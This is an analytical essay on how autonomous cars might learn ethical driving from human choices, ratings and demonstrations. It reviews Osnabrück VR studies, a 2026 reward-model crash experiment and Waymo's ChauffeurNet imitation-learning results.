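The philosopher Keeling (2017) makes two objections in a commentary on *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*. The paper finds that moral intuitions vary with context and concludes that they contain no "ground truth" independent of context. Keeling reads this conclusion as particularism, the view that no set of general principles settles what is right in every case. One of the objections is that evidence that people's intuitions vary doesn't establish particularism without further argument.

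The other objection is that facts about what drivers do cannot by themselves determine what a car ought to do. Keeling sees no reason to accept the further premise that human snap judgements settle what is right. Drivers in a crash are under pressure, while a car's designers have time to think, so it is fair to expect better decisions from the designers. Keeling would start from an established moral theory such as utilitarianism or contractualism, even if machine learning later refined the car's ethics.

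In *Response* (2018), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues deny that they depend on particularism. They say they were describing intuitions and behaviour, and that matching the test to the real situation is sensible whether or not one accepts particularism. They also point out that the four-second choices were highly consistent, which is hard to reconcile with a breakdown of critical thinking. Philosophers have also not agreed on a best theory. Utilitarianism could require a car to hit the cyclist with the helmet, much as Goodall's harm formula does with motorcyclists.

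The researchers' point about consistency answers a charge that the drivers' choices were arbitrary, but consistent choices can still reflect a shared prejudice. Their better reply is that they never meant cars to copy drivers uncritically. Anyone can read the values, so engineers can change them or remove a factor to fit the law or a moral theory. This makes the proposal more defensible but concedes much of Keeling's objection, because whoever edits the values needs a standard that did not come from the drivers.

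### At the wheel and in a survey

There would be little reason to build a virtual road if people chose the same way in a survey. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the method affects people's choices (*How does the method change what we measure?*, 2019). In the first, 43 people wore a headset and had about four seconds to choose, while 42 used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone saw some dilemmas as a realistic street and others as text on a grey background. In the second, 93 people wore headsets and had either about four seconds or less than two to choose.

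The choices were similar across methods. Participants spared children in about 90% of cases, female figures in about 60% and elderly people in about 10%. Very short time limits weakened the preference for the young, as would be expected if participants made more mistakes when rushed. In the second experiment, participants spared elderly people more often on the realistic street than in text, perhaps because some took longer to recognise them as old.

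The researchers concluded that surveys and virtual reality measure much the same thing. Their evidence comparing headsets with screens is weaker. They could rule out a large effect on the preference for sparing women, but the results on age were inconclusive. They suggest that presentation may matter less in traffic dilemmas than in the footbridge dilemma because traffic dilemmas don't make people choose between a strong rule, such as a ban on pushing someone to their death, and a better outcome.

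These participants all knew they would have to choose between two victims. In *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?*, Pradhan, Jeong and Ross (2019) did not warn their 16 drivers. After at least ten uneventful minutes in a simulator, each driver met an oncoming school bus, and a truck pulled out from behind it into the driver's lane. The brakes failed, so the driver had to swerve left into the bus, swerve right into barriers or hit the truck head-on.

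Afterwards the drivers watched a video of the situation and named the most ethical response. Eleven of the 16 chose one that avoided the bus, but only seven had avoided it while driving. With so few drivers, the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody described the crash as an ethical choice, and Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers may never have noticed the bus.

A habit of steering right may explain some of the drivers' choices. In *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025) put 31 American students in similar virtual crashes and varied whether the bus or the truck was in front. Students spared the bus 80% of the time when they could do so by going straight or steering right, but only 40% of the time when the truck was in front and sparing the bus generally meant steering left. Overall, they swerved right about twice as often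 as left. The share who spared the bus was 44% when they had four seconds to see the vehicles coming, 74% with five seconds and 61% with seven.

Wang and colleagues interpret the swerve to the right as learned risk analysis and as support for the idea that the choices were ethical. A habit of steering away from oncoming traffic explains the swerve at least as well. If an engineer had recordings only of crashes with the bus in front, they could mistake that habit for concern about the passengers, and a car trained on those recordings might hit the bus when the vehicles swapped positions.

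Surveys can also distort people's answers. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked 204 students what a car should do, showing one group drawings and the other 3D animations. In the less dangerous scenarios, the importance rating for protecting the car was 3.81 out of 5 with drawings and 3.14 with animations. Ratings for physical harm and vulnerability were higher with animations. Ratings for the victim's social status were higher too, which is harder to see as an improvement. The cause of these differences is uncertain because the animations differed from the drawings in colour, depth and movement, and the researchers tested the groups about a year apart.

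The newest work studies ordinary traffic situations rather than crashes with unavoidable victims. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked ethicists and members of the public to judge such situations in text or video. The format had mixed effects on their judgements. The driver's character had a strong and consistent influence, more so than whether the driver broke a rule or caused a collision. A model that contains only the values of obstacles cannot take the driver's character into account.

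### A ranking that a written rule may forbid

The obstacle model assigns a higher value to a boy than to a man, and a higher value to a man than to a woman. Germany's ethics code bans choices based on personal features, so a car that followed these values would violate it. An inspector could find the violation in minutes by reading the table, without running any test crashes.

As with the voting system, giving every human the same value would remove the violation. On the 2017 data this would reduce predictive accuracy very little, if at all, because the category model already does it for single humans and predicts about as well. The conflict is harder to avoid with the later data. Pucci and Gagliardi describe two larger driving studies, with 189 participants each, in which people again favoured the young as well as the larger group. In the 2019 experiments, where most choices of interest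 were between two people, age was the strongest influence. A car that ignored age would follow the code but go against most of the people whose choices it had learned from.

A reader can't tell from the table why an obstacle got its value. The 2017 experiment used only one figure for each kind of obstacle, and Sütfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a figure's appearance may have affected its value. The boy's value of 2.76 could partly reflect how that one figure looked.

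## A 2026 experiment in which human ratings pulled a car away from its rule

The voting system and the Osnabrück driving study each reduced people's choices to a short list of numbers that anyone could read. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, instead trained a neural network, partly on human ratings, to steer in unavoidable crashes. They then compared its choices with a written rule to minimise casualties. The network's choices matched the rule in 42.5% of test cases. When they trained it without the ratings, agreement peaked at 90.3%.

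The Stony Brook University researchers conclude that the network had learned how people really judge such crashes. Something in the rating process clearly pulled the network away from the rule, but the results are consistent with several explanations, some of which have little to do with ethics.

### Two hundred crashes and a codebook

The Ethical Decision Head is an addition to a car's ordinary driving software. It takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision, and can then maintain course, swerve left or swerve right.

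Each of the 200 scenarios is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and lane, the number of passengers, and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions. The list matches the features available in CARLA, a driving simulator, but the researchers did not simulate any driving. The network made one decision per scenario. The researchers trained it on 160 scenarios and kept the other 40 for testing.

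A written codebook gives the correct answer to each scenario under an ethical theory. The utilitarian answer is the direction with the fewest pedestrian casualties. That means maintaining course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. To test whether the rules were clear, two people applied them independently, and the team revised the codebook wherever the two disagreed. This process didn't test whether anyone approved of the rules.

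The ratings came from a separate exercise in which two people from a college population picked the more ethically appropriate manoeuvre from each pair of possible ones. Neither had studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics.

### From comparisons to a reward

The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model. It takes the 40 numbers and a proposed action and produces a single score, *R*. The probability that a rater prefers manoeuvre A to manoeuvre B is then

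$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has the same form as the Osnabrück obstacle model. If A scores two points higher than B, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable. The error for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the error is 0.13 if the rater picks A and 2.13 if the rater picks B, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

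Unlike the obstacle model, a neural network can give a different score to every combination of circumstances and action, which makes it more flexible but harder to interpret. Its training data also records only which option the rater preferred. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that a single comparison compresses a judgement with many parts, which makes it hard for a model to learn which qualities decided it. A rater who prefers a right swerve may have counted the pedestrians or may dislike steering towards oncoming traffic.

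Raters' choices also depend on how capable they think the car is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a short road along a cliff edge and a longer road away from it. Raters who care equally about safety and time will prefer the cliff road if they trust the car and the detour if they doubt it. In a study, the researchers changed participants' preferences just by changing their beliefs about the system's abilities. A standard reward model would treat the new preferences as a change in values.

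In the Stony Brook experiment, a second network then learned from the reward model's scores by trial and error. It made two million training decisions, about 12,500 for each training scenario. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation, a method that limits how much each round of training can change the network.

### How a learned score can outweigh a penalty

The network's total reward for an action combines three parts:

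$$R_{\text{total}} = 0.3\,R_{\text{base}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{explicit}}$$

*R*<sub>base</sub> contains programmed safety penalties, and *R*<sub>learned</sub> is the reward model's score. *R*<sub>explicit</sub> is an optional ethical rule, which the researchers switched off by default by setting λ to 0. Before adding the learned scores, the software rescales them and limits them to between −3 and 3.

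In an example with invented scores, maintaining course has a safety penalty of 5 and swerving left has none, but the raters tended to prefer maintaining course.

| | Swerve left | Maintain course |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 0 | −5 |
| Learned score | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.3 × base score | 0 | −1.50 |
| 0.7 × learned score | −1.05 | +1.05 |
| Total reward | −1.05 | −0.45 |

Maintaining course has the higher total, so training makes the car more likely to do it despite the penalty. Two learned scores can differ by at most 6, which can shift a comparison by 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. A base penalty is certain to outweigh that difference only if it is greater than 14, since 0.3 × 14 = 4.2.

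Mbrice and colleagues describe the base penalties as hard safety constraints, but in a weighted sum they are soft ones, so learning could override a programmed rule, as Lim and Taeihagh feared. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the base penalties, so it is unknown whether this happened in the experiment.

When the optional rule is on, it subtracts a full 100 points from any swerve that hits a pedestrian, far more than the ratings' shift of 4.2 could cancel. But the penalty applies only during training, so it doesn't justify the researchers' claim that the rule ensures the network will never choose such a swerve, whatever the other weights. In use, the software takes the action the network gives the highest probability, and no separate code checks for pedestrians in the way. In an unfamiliar situation, the network could still choose a swerve that training would have penalised.

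The penalty also represents Kant's ethics poorly. It is meant to stop the car from using people as a means to an end, but a car that swerves away from five people and hits one isn't using that person, since the swerve would have saved the five even if that person hadn't been there. The rule would forbid this swerve and impose no penalty for driving straight into the five.

### The missing left turn

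With the ratings included, the network matched the codebook in 17 of the 40 test scenarios. It never chose to swerve left in the 200 scenarios, although left was the correct answer in half of them, and split its choices between staying on course and swerving right. After training without the reward model, it used all three directions in roughly the codebook's proportions.

The two headline figures aren't measured in quite the same way. The 90.3% is the network's peak during training. It can't be a share of the 40 test scenarios, because 36 correct answers would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%. It doesn't match a whole number of the 160 training scenarios or the full 200 either, so it may be an average over many training decisions. The 42.5% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, but the gap between the two figures is still far too large to be chance.

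A program that always swerved left would have scored about 50%, so the trained network did no better than a constant answer. But the network never swerved left, which limited its score to about 50%, and it came close to that limit because it had learned most of the rule apart from left swerves. If the test set had the same mix of answers as the full set, 20 of its 40 scenarios called for a left swerve, and the network was right in 17 of the other 20.

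The disappearance of left swerves may also overstate how far the network's probability of choosing them had fallen. During testing, the software always took the most probable action. If the network gave swerving left a probability of 40% in every scenario and another action 45%, the results would contain no left swerves.

Mbrice and colleagues also trained a Kantian version. They interpreted Kantian ethics as a duty to maintain course, so the codebook's answer was the same in all 200 scenarios, and a program could get every one right without using the input. They therefore present the Kantian version's success as a check that the training software worked, not as evidence that it had learned Kantian reasoning.

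The Kantian version is limited even as a check, because it never needed to swerve left and so couldn't have exposed a fault that affected only left swerves. The utilitarian version trained without ratings did swerve left, which rules out such a fault in the driving network, but not in the reward model or in the way the team recorded the ratings.

### Bias, habit or noise

Mbrice and colleagues report that the network departed from minimising casualties in about half the scenarios and favoured self-sacrifice. They think the raters rewarded heroism and preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to steering harm towards someone else. They link this to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from action more harshly than equal or greater harm from inaction. They also cite Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's finding that people approve of self-sacrificing cars but would rather not ride in them.

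Other research makes both preferences plausible. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes a study by Meder and colleagues in which people preferred a car to stay in its lane even when a simple count of the consequences favoured swerving. This preference was stronger for self-driving cars than for human drivers. In a virtual-reality experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues, drivers showed omission bias when they had four seconds to decide but not when they had one. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) found that people's judgements depended on whose perspective they took. According to the summary in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, most participants favoured sacrificing the passenger to save the pedestrian,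 even when they took the passenger's perspective.

But omission bias doesn't explain what the network did. Swerving right is as much an action as swerving left, so a bias towards inaction should have reduced both. If the test set had the same mix as the full set, maintaining course was correct in only 12 scenarios. To choose correctly in 17, the network must then have swerved right in at least five of the eight scenarios that called for it.

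The self-sacrifice explanation also has a problem. The paper never says which of the three directions sacrifices the passengers. It sometimes describes the rule as minimising total casualties, but the codebook's answers minimise pedestrian casualties. If the rule counts only pedestrians, a car that crashed itself to spare them all would usually be following it.

A habit of avoiding oncoming traffic would better explain the missing left turn. It may also explain the right swerves in Wang, Miller and Zhang's simulator study. The two raters may have imagined a left swerve as going into oncoming traffic and marked it down for that reason, regardless of the pedestrian counts. The experiment didn't test this.

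It could have done so with paired scenarios. *OMIT the Action* (2026), which tests language models for omission bias, presents each dilemma in two versions where doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes, rather than treating a high rate of inaction as proof of the bias. In one pair, a deer dies only if the decision-maker acts in the first version, and dies unless the decision-maker steps in in the second. Someone who recommends doing nothing both times is responding to the difference between acting and not acting, rather than to what happens to the deer.

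One version of the car scenario could put five people ahead and one to the left, and another could put one ahead and five to the left. Raters who preferred to maintain course in both would show omission bias. Mirroring the first version, so that the one person is on the right, would show whether they objected to swerving or only to swerving left.

Mbrice and colleagues also give a different explanation in the caption to a graph of the reward signals, where they blame "overfitting to human preference noise". Overfitting means learning the quirks of particular ratings instead of a pattern that would hold for new ones. Elsewhere, they write that the raters taught the network a coherent objective and that the model learned the raters' preference "faithfully". These accounts conflict, since noise contains no coherent objective to learn.

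The graph isn't enough to prove that the reward model overfitted the ratings. It shows the learned reward levelling off while performance by the codebook's standard keeps falling. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as a stage at which a higher score from a stand-in reward means a lower true reward, and in the Stony Brook experiment the "true" reward came from the codebook. The two lines would therefore separate even if the raters sincerely disagreed with the codebook and the reward model had learned their views perfectly. To demonstrate overfitting, the researchers would have had to test the reward model on ratings it hadn't seen.

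The experiment had the conditions for overfitting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that driving up a learned reward did more damage when the reward model had less data and when a quarter of its labels were wrong. The smallest training set in that paper had 10,000 examples, while comparing the three actions within each of the 200 crash scenarios gives only 600 distinct pairs. Mbrice and colleagues had already reduced how often they updated the reward model, from every 10 rounds of training to every 50, because it was overfitting. That change may have left the model undertrained. If a round means one batch of 2,048 decisions, the whole run included only about 19 updates, each on 32 comparisons.

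### What two raters can show

Two raters can't establish what people in general prefer. On any pair of manoeuvres, the share who prefer A can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the data can hardly distinguish a mild preference from a unanimous one. Mbrice and colleagues don't report how often the two raters agreed. They acknowledge that their finding applies only to these two raters, yet they suggest in their abstract that a car trained this way learns ethics "as humans live it".

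By contrast, Awad and colleagues found a strong preference for sparing more lives in the much larger Moral Machine survey. That survey has its own biases, but it gives little reason to think that most people would reject the casualty-minimising answer in half of all crashes.

More raters would help only if their answers reflected stable views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined ratings of language-model conversations. One person rated the same greeting and polite reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, less consistent raters also judged content to be less harmful, so averaging wouldn't cancel out their errors. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is unclear whether the remaining ratings would train a better model. Still, repeating a few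 crash comparisons on another day would have shown whether each of the two Stony Brook raters answered consistently.

### Could the reward model have revealed the cause?

Mbrice and colleagues found the source of the trouble by training a second version without the ratings. This was a sensible comparison, but it removed both the raters and the reward model, so it couldn't distinguish unusual preferences from bad software. A third version could have used artificial raters that always followed the codebook. If the left swerve had disappeared again, the human raters would not have been to blame.

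The researchers could also have examined the reward model directly. With three actions in each of 200 scenarios, a computer could list all 600 scores almost instantly. If left swerves scored well in many scenarios, the driving network had failed to follow the reward model. If they always scored badly, the researchers could then count how often the raters had chosen a left swerve when offered one. Frequent choices would suggest that the reward model was badly fitted, while rare ones would suggest that the low scores reflected the raters' choices.

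Engineers could then change one input at a time and check the scores. Adding pedestrians ahead of the car should raise the score for swerving, and mirroring the scenario should swap the scores for left and right, unless traffic or road layout justifies a difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks during training, including accuracy on unseen comparisons and a review of examples with extreme scores. Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that the scores are reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can fit the existing ratings well and still be unreliable in the high-scoring cases that training leads to.

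None of these tests requires a readable rule. By the paper's description, the driving network alone has about 44,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 23 in the voting system, and nobody could understand the network by reading them. People could still find out which actions it avoids and which part of the training caused this. The scores don't show the raters' reasons, but people could ask the raters.

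The codebook made the departure visible. Engineers usually turn to ratings because they have no written answer for each case. Without one here, the 42.5% figure could not have been calculated, and a network that never swerved left might have seemed cautious.

Disagreement between raters could be a warning sign when there is no codebook. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes giving a reward less weight where raters disagree. This would limit the influence of contested judgements, though it wouldn't catch a bias that all the raters shared.

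### Ratings of ordinary manoeuvres

Nobody appears to have published a reply to the Stony Brook paper or repeated its experiment. The closest recent studies mostly use ratings of driving on real roads. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), expert raters at the self-driving company Waymo scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10 at critical moments in rare situations, such as a scooter falling in front of the car. The researchers use the ratings to evaluate driving systems, because several paths can be reasonable at the same moment.

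Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, trained a model to judge which of two paths is better. They compared it with a rule-based score that penalises a car for staying more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even if it moved over to pass a stopped vehicle. The score agreed with a human annotator on 41.4% of 1,166 test pairs, and the model agreed with the annotator on 76%. Song and colleagues chose situations in which the rule tends to fail, so the 41.4% doesn't describe its general performance. They treat disagreement between the rule and human judgement as evidence against the rule, whereas Mbrice and colleagues treat it as evidence against the ratings.

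The trained judge's 76% is also slightly below what a program would score by always choosing the human driver's path. Each pair included one such path, and the annotator preferred it in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so a program that could recognise it would score 78% without judging anything else about the situation. Song and colleagues did guard against the simpler shortcut of always preferring the path that left the lane. Many of their pairs set a human who left the lane against an artificial path that stayed in it, so they added pairs with the roles reversed. The paper's main author made all the annotations.

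Human raters are expensive, and researchers are replacing some of them with AI models. Song and colleagues used GPT-5 to label part of their training data. *VL-DPO* (2026) first trains a driving model on the highest-rated human paths, then on pairs ranked by a model that interprets images and text. It uses direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the driving model from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Engineers could have listed the reward scores at Stony Brook, but this method would leave them no separate scores to list.

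AI raters can also have an omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. By comparing models before and after fine-tuning, the researchers traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A car trained on such a model's ratings could learn a stronger preference for inaction than one trained on human ratings.

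*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) keeps the trial-and-error training but replaces the ratings with a written measure of ethical risk. This resembles the Stony Brook run without ratings, and it avoids the raters' biases by leaving the ethical judgement to whoever writes the measure.

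## Waymo's ChauffeurNet and the limits of copying good drivers

Most driving involves no choice of victim, so engineers who want a car to learn from people can record good drivers. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, tested how far this could go. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a neural network on about 60 days of continuous driving by experts. Goodall had worried that a car trained on human conduct would copy people's faults. The experts in Waymo's data drove well, but a network that only copied them still hit parked cars.

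### What the network learned from

ChauffeurNet worked from overhead maps of the car's surroundings, not directly from camera images. A separate perception system found the objects around the car and drew them on these maps, each 80 metres square. Together, the maps also showed the lanes, stop signs, traffic lights, speed limits, intended route and the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians all appeared as plain boxes. The network used the maps to predict where the car should be at ten moments over the next two seconds, and a controller converted those points into steering and acceleration.

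ChauffeurNet's input showed other road users as boxes, with nothing about anyone's sex or status, so it could not favour a doctor over a homeless person the way Moral Machine respondents could. The lack of personal detail also meant it could hardly have learned to give a blind pedestrian extra room.

The researchers put the number of training examples at 30 million in one place and 26 million in another. In each example, the network gave every pixel of the map a probability of being the car's next position. Training then penalised it according to the probability it had given to the place where the expert really went:

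$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{position}} = -\log P(\text{expert's position})$$

The penalty was 0.69 if the network gave the expert's actual next position a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Similar penalties covered the car's direction, speed and outline. None of these penalties was based on safety, the law or other people, so pedestrians affected what the network learned only through how the expert drove near them.

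### Repairing the copy

Copying worked well in simple simulated situations, such as stopping at a red light or following a lane, but failed when something went slightly wrong. Expert drivers don't get into near-collisions to show a network how to escape them, and the training data contained no real collisions.

Bansal and colleagues therefore added altered driving examples to the training data. They took recorded paths, shifted the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees in the middle, and drew a smooth path back to the expert's end point. Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road. The researchers gave the altered examples a tenth of the normal weight so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

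They also added penalties for overlapping another road user and for leaving the road. The total that training tried to reduce was then

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{imit}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}} + w_{\text{env}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}$$

where the first part rewards copying and the second contains the penalties, along with some extra prediction tasks. In the final version, the software set the copying weight to zero on a random half of the examples, a method the researchers call imitation dropout.

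Waymo's researchers compared five versions of ChauffeurNet in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. In one situation, a parked car partly blocked the way. In another, the self-driving car started off-centre and at an angle as it approached a curve.

| Training | Hit the parked car | Recovered on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | About half the time | Never |
| Disturbances added | About half the time | Half the time |
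| Disturbances and penalties added | About half the time | Half the time |
| The same, with copying at half weight | About half the time | Always |
| The same, with copying off for half the examples | 10% | Always |

Adding the penalties was not enough to stop the collisions with the parked car. The last two versions give copying the same average weight, yet only the last one usually got past. This is likely because its training sometimes applied the penalties without also training the model to copy the expert's path. Some runs began so fast that perhaps no driver could have avoided the parked car, so the 10% collision rate is useful mainly for comparison.

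When the last version approached a slow car at high speed, it twice tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. The half-weight version handled the fastest approaches better.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how closely two versions of ChauffeurNet predicted the experts' paths in 10,000 recorded examples. The version trained only to copy the experts predicted their paths more closely than the final version but drove far worse, so a company that chose between them by how closely they matched good drivers would have chosen the wrong one.

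Waymo tested the final version in a minivan on a private track, where it handled curves, turns and stop signs. The researchers acknowledged that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) describes the planner then used in the company's cars as combining machine learning with explicit reasoning.

### The values in the penalties

By adding penalties, the researchers put written values back into a system that was supposed to learn from examples. The collision penalty at each moment is

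$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B(x,y)\,\text{Obj}(x,y)$$

*B* is the predicted probability that the car will cover a pixel, *Obj* is 1 if another road user occupies that pixel and 0 otherwise, and *WH* is the number of pixels in the image. The formula measures the area of the overlap, regardless of who is inside it.

Each pixel represents 20 centimetres. A pedestrian in a box 60 centimetres square covers 9 pixels, and a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 200. Driving over the pedestrian adds at most 9 to the sum at any moment, while overlapping a parked car by 40 centimetres along its full length adds about 45. The off-road penalty uses the same units and weight, so putting half the car over the kerb to avoid the pedestrian would add about 100.

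The researchers did not present these penalties as a ranking of harms, and nobody would defend them as one. ChauffeurNet also learned from recordings of expert drivers, who keep clear of pedestrians, and there is no evidence that it behaved as the penalties alone would suggest. But none of the three situations used to compare the versions involved a pedestrian. Anyone who works through the formula can see its flaw, but only tests could show how it affected the network.

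As in the Stony Brook work, the penalties apply only during training, and nothing in ChauffeurNet would block a dangerous path while the car is driving. Bansal and colleagues suggest that engineers could add a hard constraint on the network's output, for instance to keep every path within the speed limit.

### How small errors grow

The failure to recover on the curve is an example of a problem that Ross and Bagnell had already described mathematically in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). When a system copies an expert, its actions affect the situations it faces next. A slightly late turn leaves the car closer to the kerb than any expert would have been, which makes the next decision harder and another error more likely.

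Suppose the copier makes *T* decisions in a row, each costing between 0 and 1, and errs with probability *ε* in the situations that the experts recorded. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the earlier result as

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\varepsilon$$

Here *J* is the expected total cost, first for the copier and then for the expert. With 100 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, the copier would make 0.1 mistakes on average if errors didn't affect later decisions. Under the bound, its expected cost can exceed the expert's by up to 10. The difference reaches 10 if all the risk falls on the first decision, which the copier gets wrong 10% of the time, and that mistake makes every later decision wrong too. Over 200 decisions, the average number of mistakes doubles to 0.2, while the limit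 on the extra cost quadruples to 40.

This is a worst case, and mistakes on the road often do less harm. If a good driver could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most 3, the bound would be 3*Tε*, or 0.3 for 100 decisions. But *ε* would then have to be the copier's error rate in the situations it gets itself into. To reduce that rate, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, in which the copier drives, an expert gives the right action for each point, and the copier trains again on the enlarged data.

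DAgger is hard to use with real cars because someone has to let the learner make mistakes. Waymo used invented disturbances instead, and the results on the curve suggest that they worked. The network never recovered when trained by copying alone, but it recovered half the time when only the disturbances were added. However, the disturbances covered only small departures from the experts' paths, and the network still sometimes drove too aggressively in rare situations.

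### Stopping only when already slowing

A network trained to copy drivers can also learn to take the right action from the wrong cue. Expert drivers begin to slow down before a stop sign, and ChauffeurNet's input included the car's recent positions. A network could therefore predict most stops by continuing any slowdown that had already begun. It would appear to obey the sign in the recordings, but it would drive straight through on the road, where it would have to begin the slowdown itself.

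de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give a simpler example in which a network learns from pictures that include the dashboard. A light there comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian is in the way. Covering the dashboard makes it a better driver.

The same pattern appeared in another team's results from a realistic video game. Adding the car's past path to a network's input made it better at predicting the recorded actions but worse at driving. It averaged 6.49 collisions with the past path and 3.38 without it. Collision counts varied widely between runs, but distance driven and the number of human interventions were also worse with the past path.

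More recordings of the same kind may not help, because the light will be on whenever the driver brakes in those too. In the researchers' experiments with simple control tasks and games, networks given their previous action as input either needed many more demonstrations or failed completely.

Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples, which forced the network to look for other explanations of the expert's driving. They ran 20 scenarios with and without stop signs, and 20 with and without other vehicles. The car behaved correctly in all of them, stopping at the signs and driving on when they were gone. The tests gave good evidence of what the network was responding to without anyone having to find a readable rule inside it. But such tests cover only the cues that someone thinks to remove. A car that stops for people on a marked crossing may be responding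 to the people or to the crossing, and testers would need a scene with only one of them to find out which.

De Haan and colleagues proposed a more systematic search. They trained one network that could work with any combination of its inputs (ten inputs give 1,024 combinations). To find the right combination, they either asked an expert about cases where different combinations led to different actions, or let the network drive with different combinations. In their experiments, this worked significantly better than hiding inputs at random, but a car would need a good simulator for these tests because bad combinations could cause crashes.

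The problem remains open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and notes that each case has so far needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert. It also cites earlier work that attributed such failures to drift into unfamiliar situations, not to confusion about causes. The stop sign failure is hard to explain that way, since the car could be in a normal position when it fails to slow down.

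### What the designers of a learned driver decide

The final version passed parked cars well and slow cars less well, though nobody at Waymo decided that it should. This behaviour resulted from the data, weights and penalties the researchers chose. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers Basl and Behrends (2020) argue that such indirect control changes the ethical question. With machine learning, a programmer can influence whom the car spares only through training, and training for one situation may change what the car does in others. People who use trolley cases to guide car design assume instead that once we know whom the car should spare, a programmer can make it do so.

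They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants half the training data to be about unavoidable crashes. The other wants none, because such crashes are rare and training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving. As an invented example, suppose a fleet trained only on ordinary driving causes 20 deaths a year in ordinary crashes and kills five people in one unavoidable crash where it could have killed one. A fleet also trained on unavoidable crashes kills only one person in that crash but causes 30 deaths in ordinary ones. The totals are 25 and 31, so both programmers should prefer the first fleet, even though it makes the worse choice in the unavoidable crash.

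The ChauffeurNet tests support the claim that such choices interact, since the change that helped most with parked cars made the car too aggressive behind slow ones. But they interact because one network handles every situation. Engineers could train a separate component for crashes, like the Ethical Decision Head, or write rules for them, without altering the network that handles ordinary driving. They would still have to make sure the crash component or rules didn't switch on by mistake.

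Basl and Behrends also base part of their argument on cars' use of machine learning, at least to detect objects. A car with learned detection and a programmed planner can still follow a written rule about whom to spare, even if it sometimes misidentifies the people in front of it. Their argument therefore applies most strongly to end-to-end driving models such as Tesla's.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), Keeling, who criticised the Osnabrück study, defends the use of trolley cases against objections, including the argument that they address the wrong question. Basl and Behrends still give trolley cases a role, because their two programmers need a principle to aim at and a trolley case may help to justify it.

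### Ordinary crossings

The philosopher Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that cars will often face a true dilemma. At low speed, a car may have time to choose between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a wall, but its passengers would probably survive hitting the wall. At a speed that would kill them, the car may not have enough control to choose. Himmelreich's argument doesn't depend on such crashes being rare, since a large fleet will eventually face them.

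Himmelreich would rather look at everyday situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view. People judge intuitively how much to slow down, but that judgement is hard to write as code because the right speed depends on the car behind, the neighbourhood and the time of day. Copying drivers avoids writing the rule, but the car also learns their habits. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to yield varied with the pedestrian's age and race. Pedestrians may also treat driverless cars differently, for instance by stepping out because they know the car will stop, and a car trained on recordings of human drivers would not be prepared for that.

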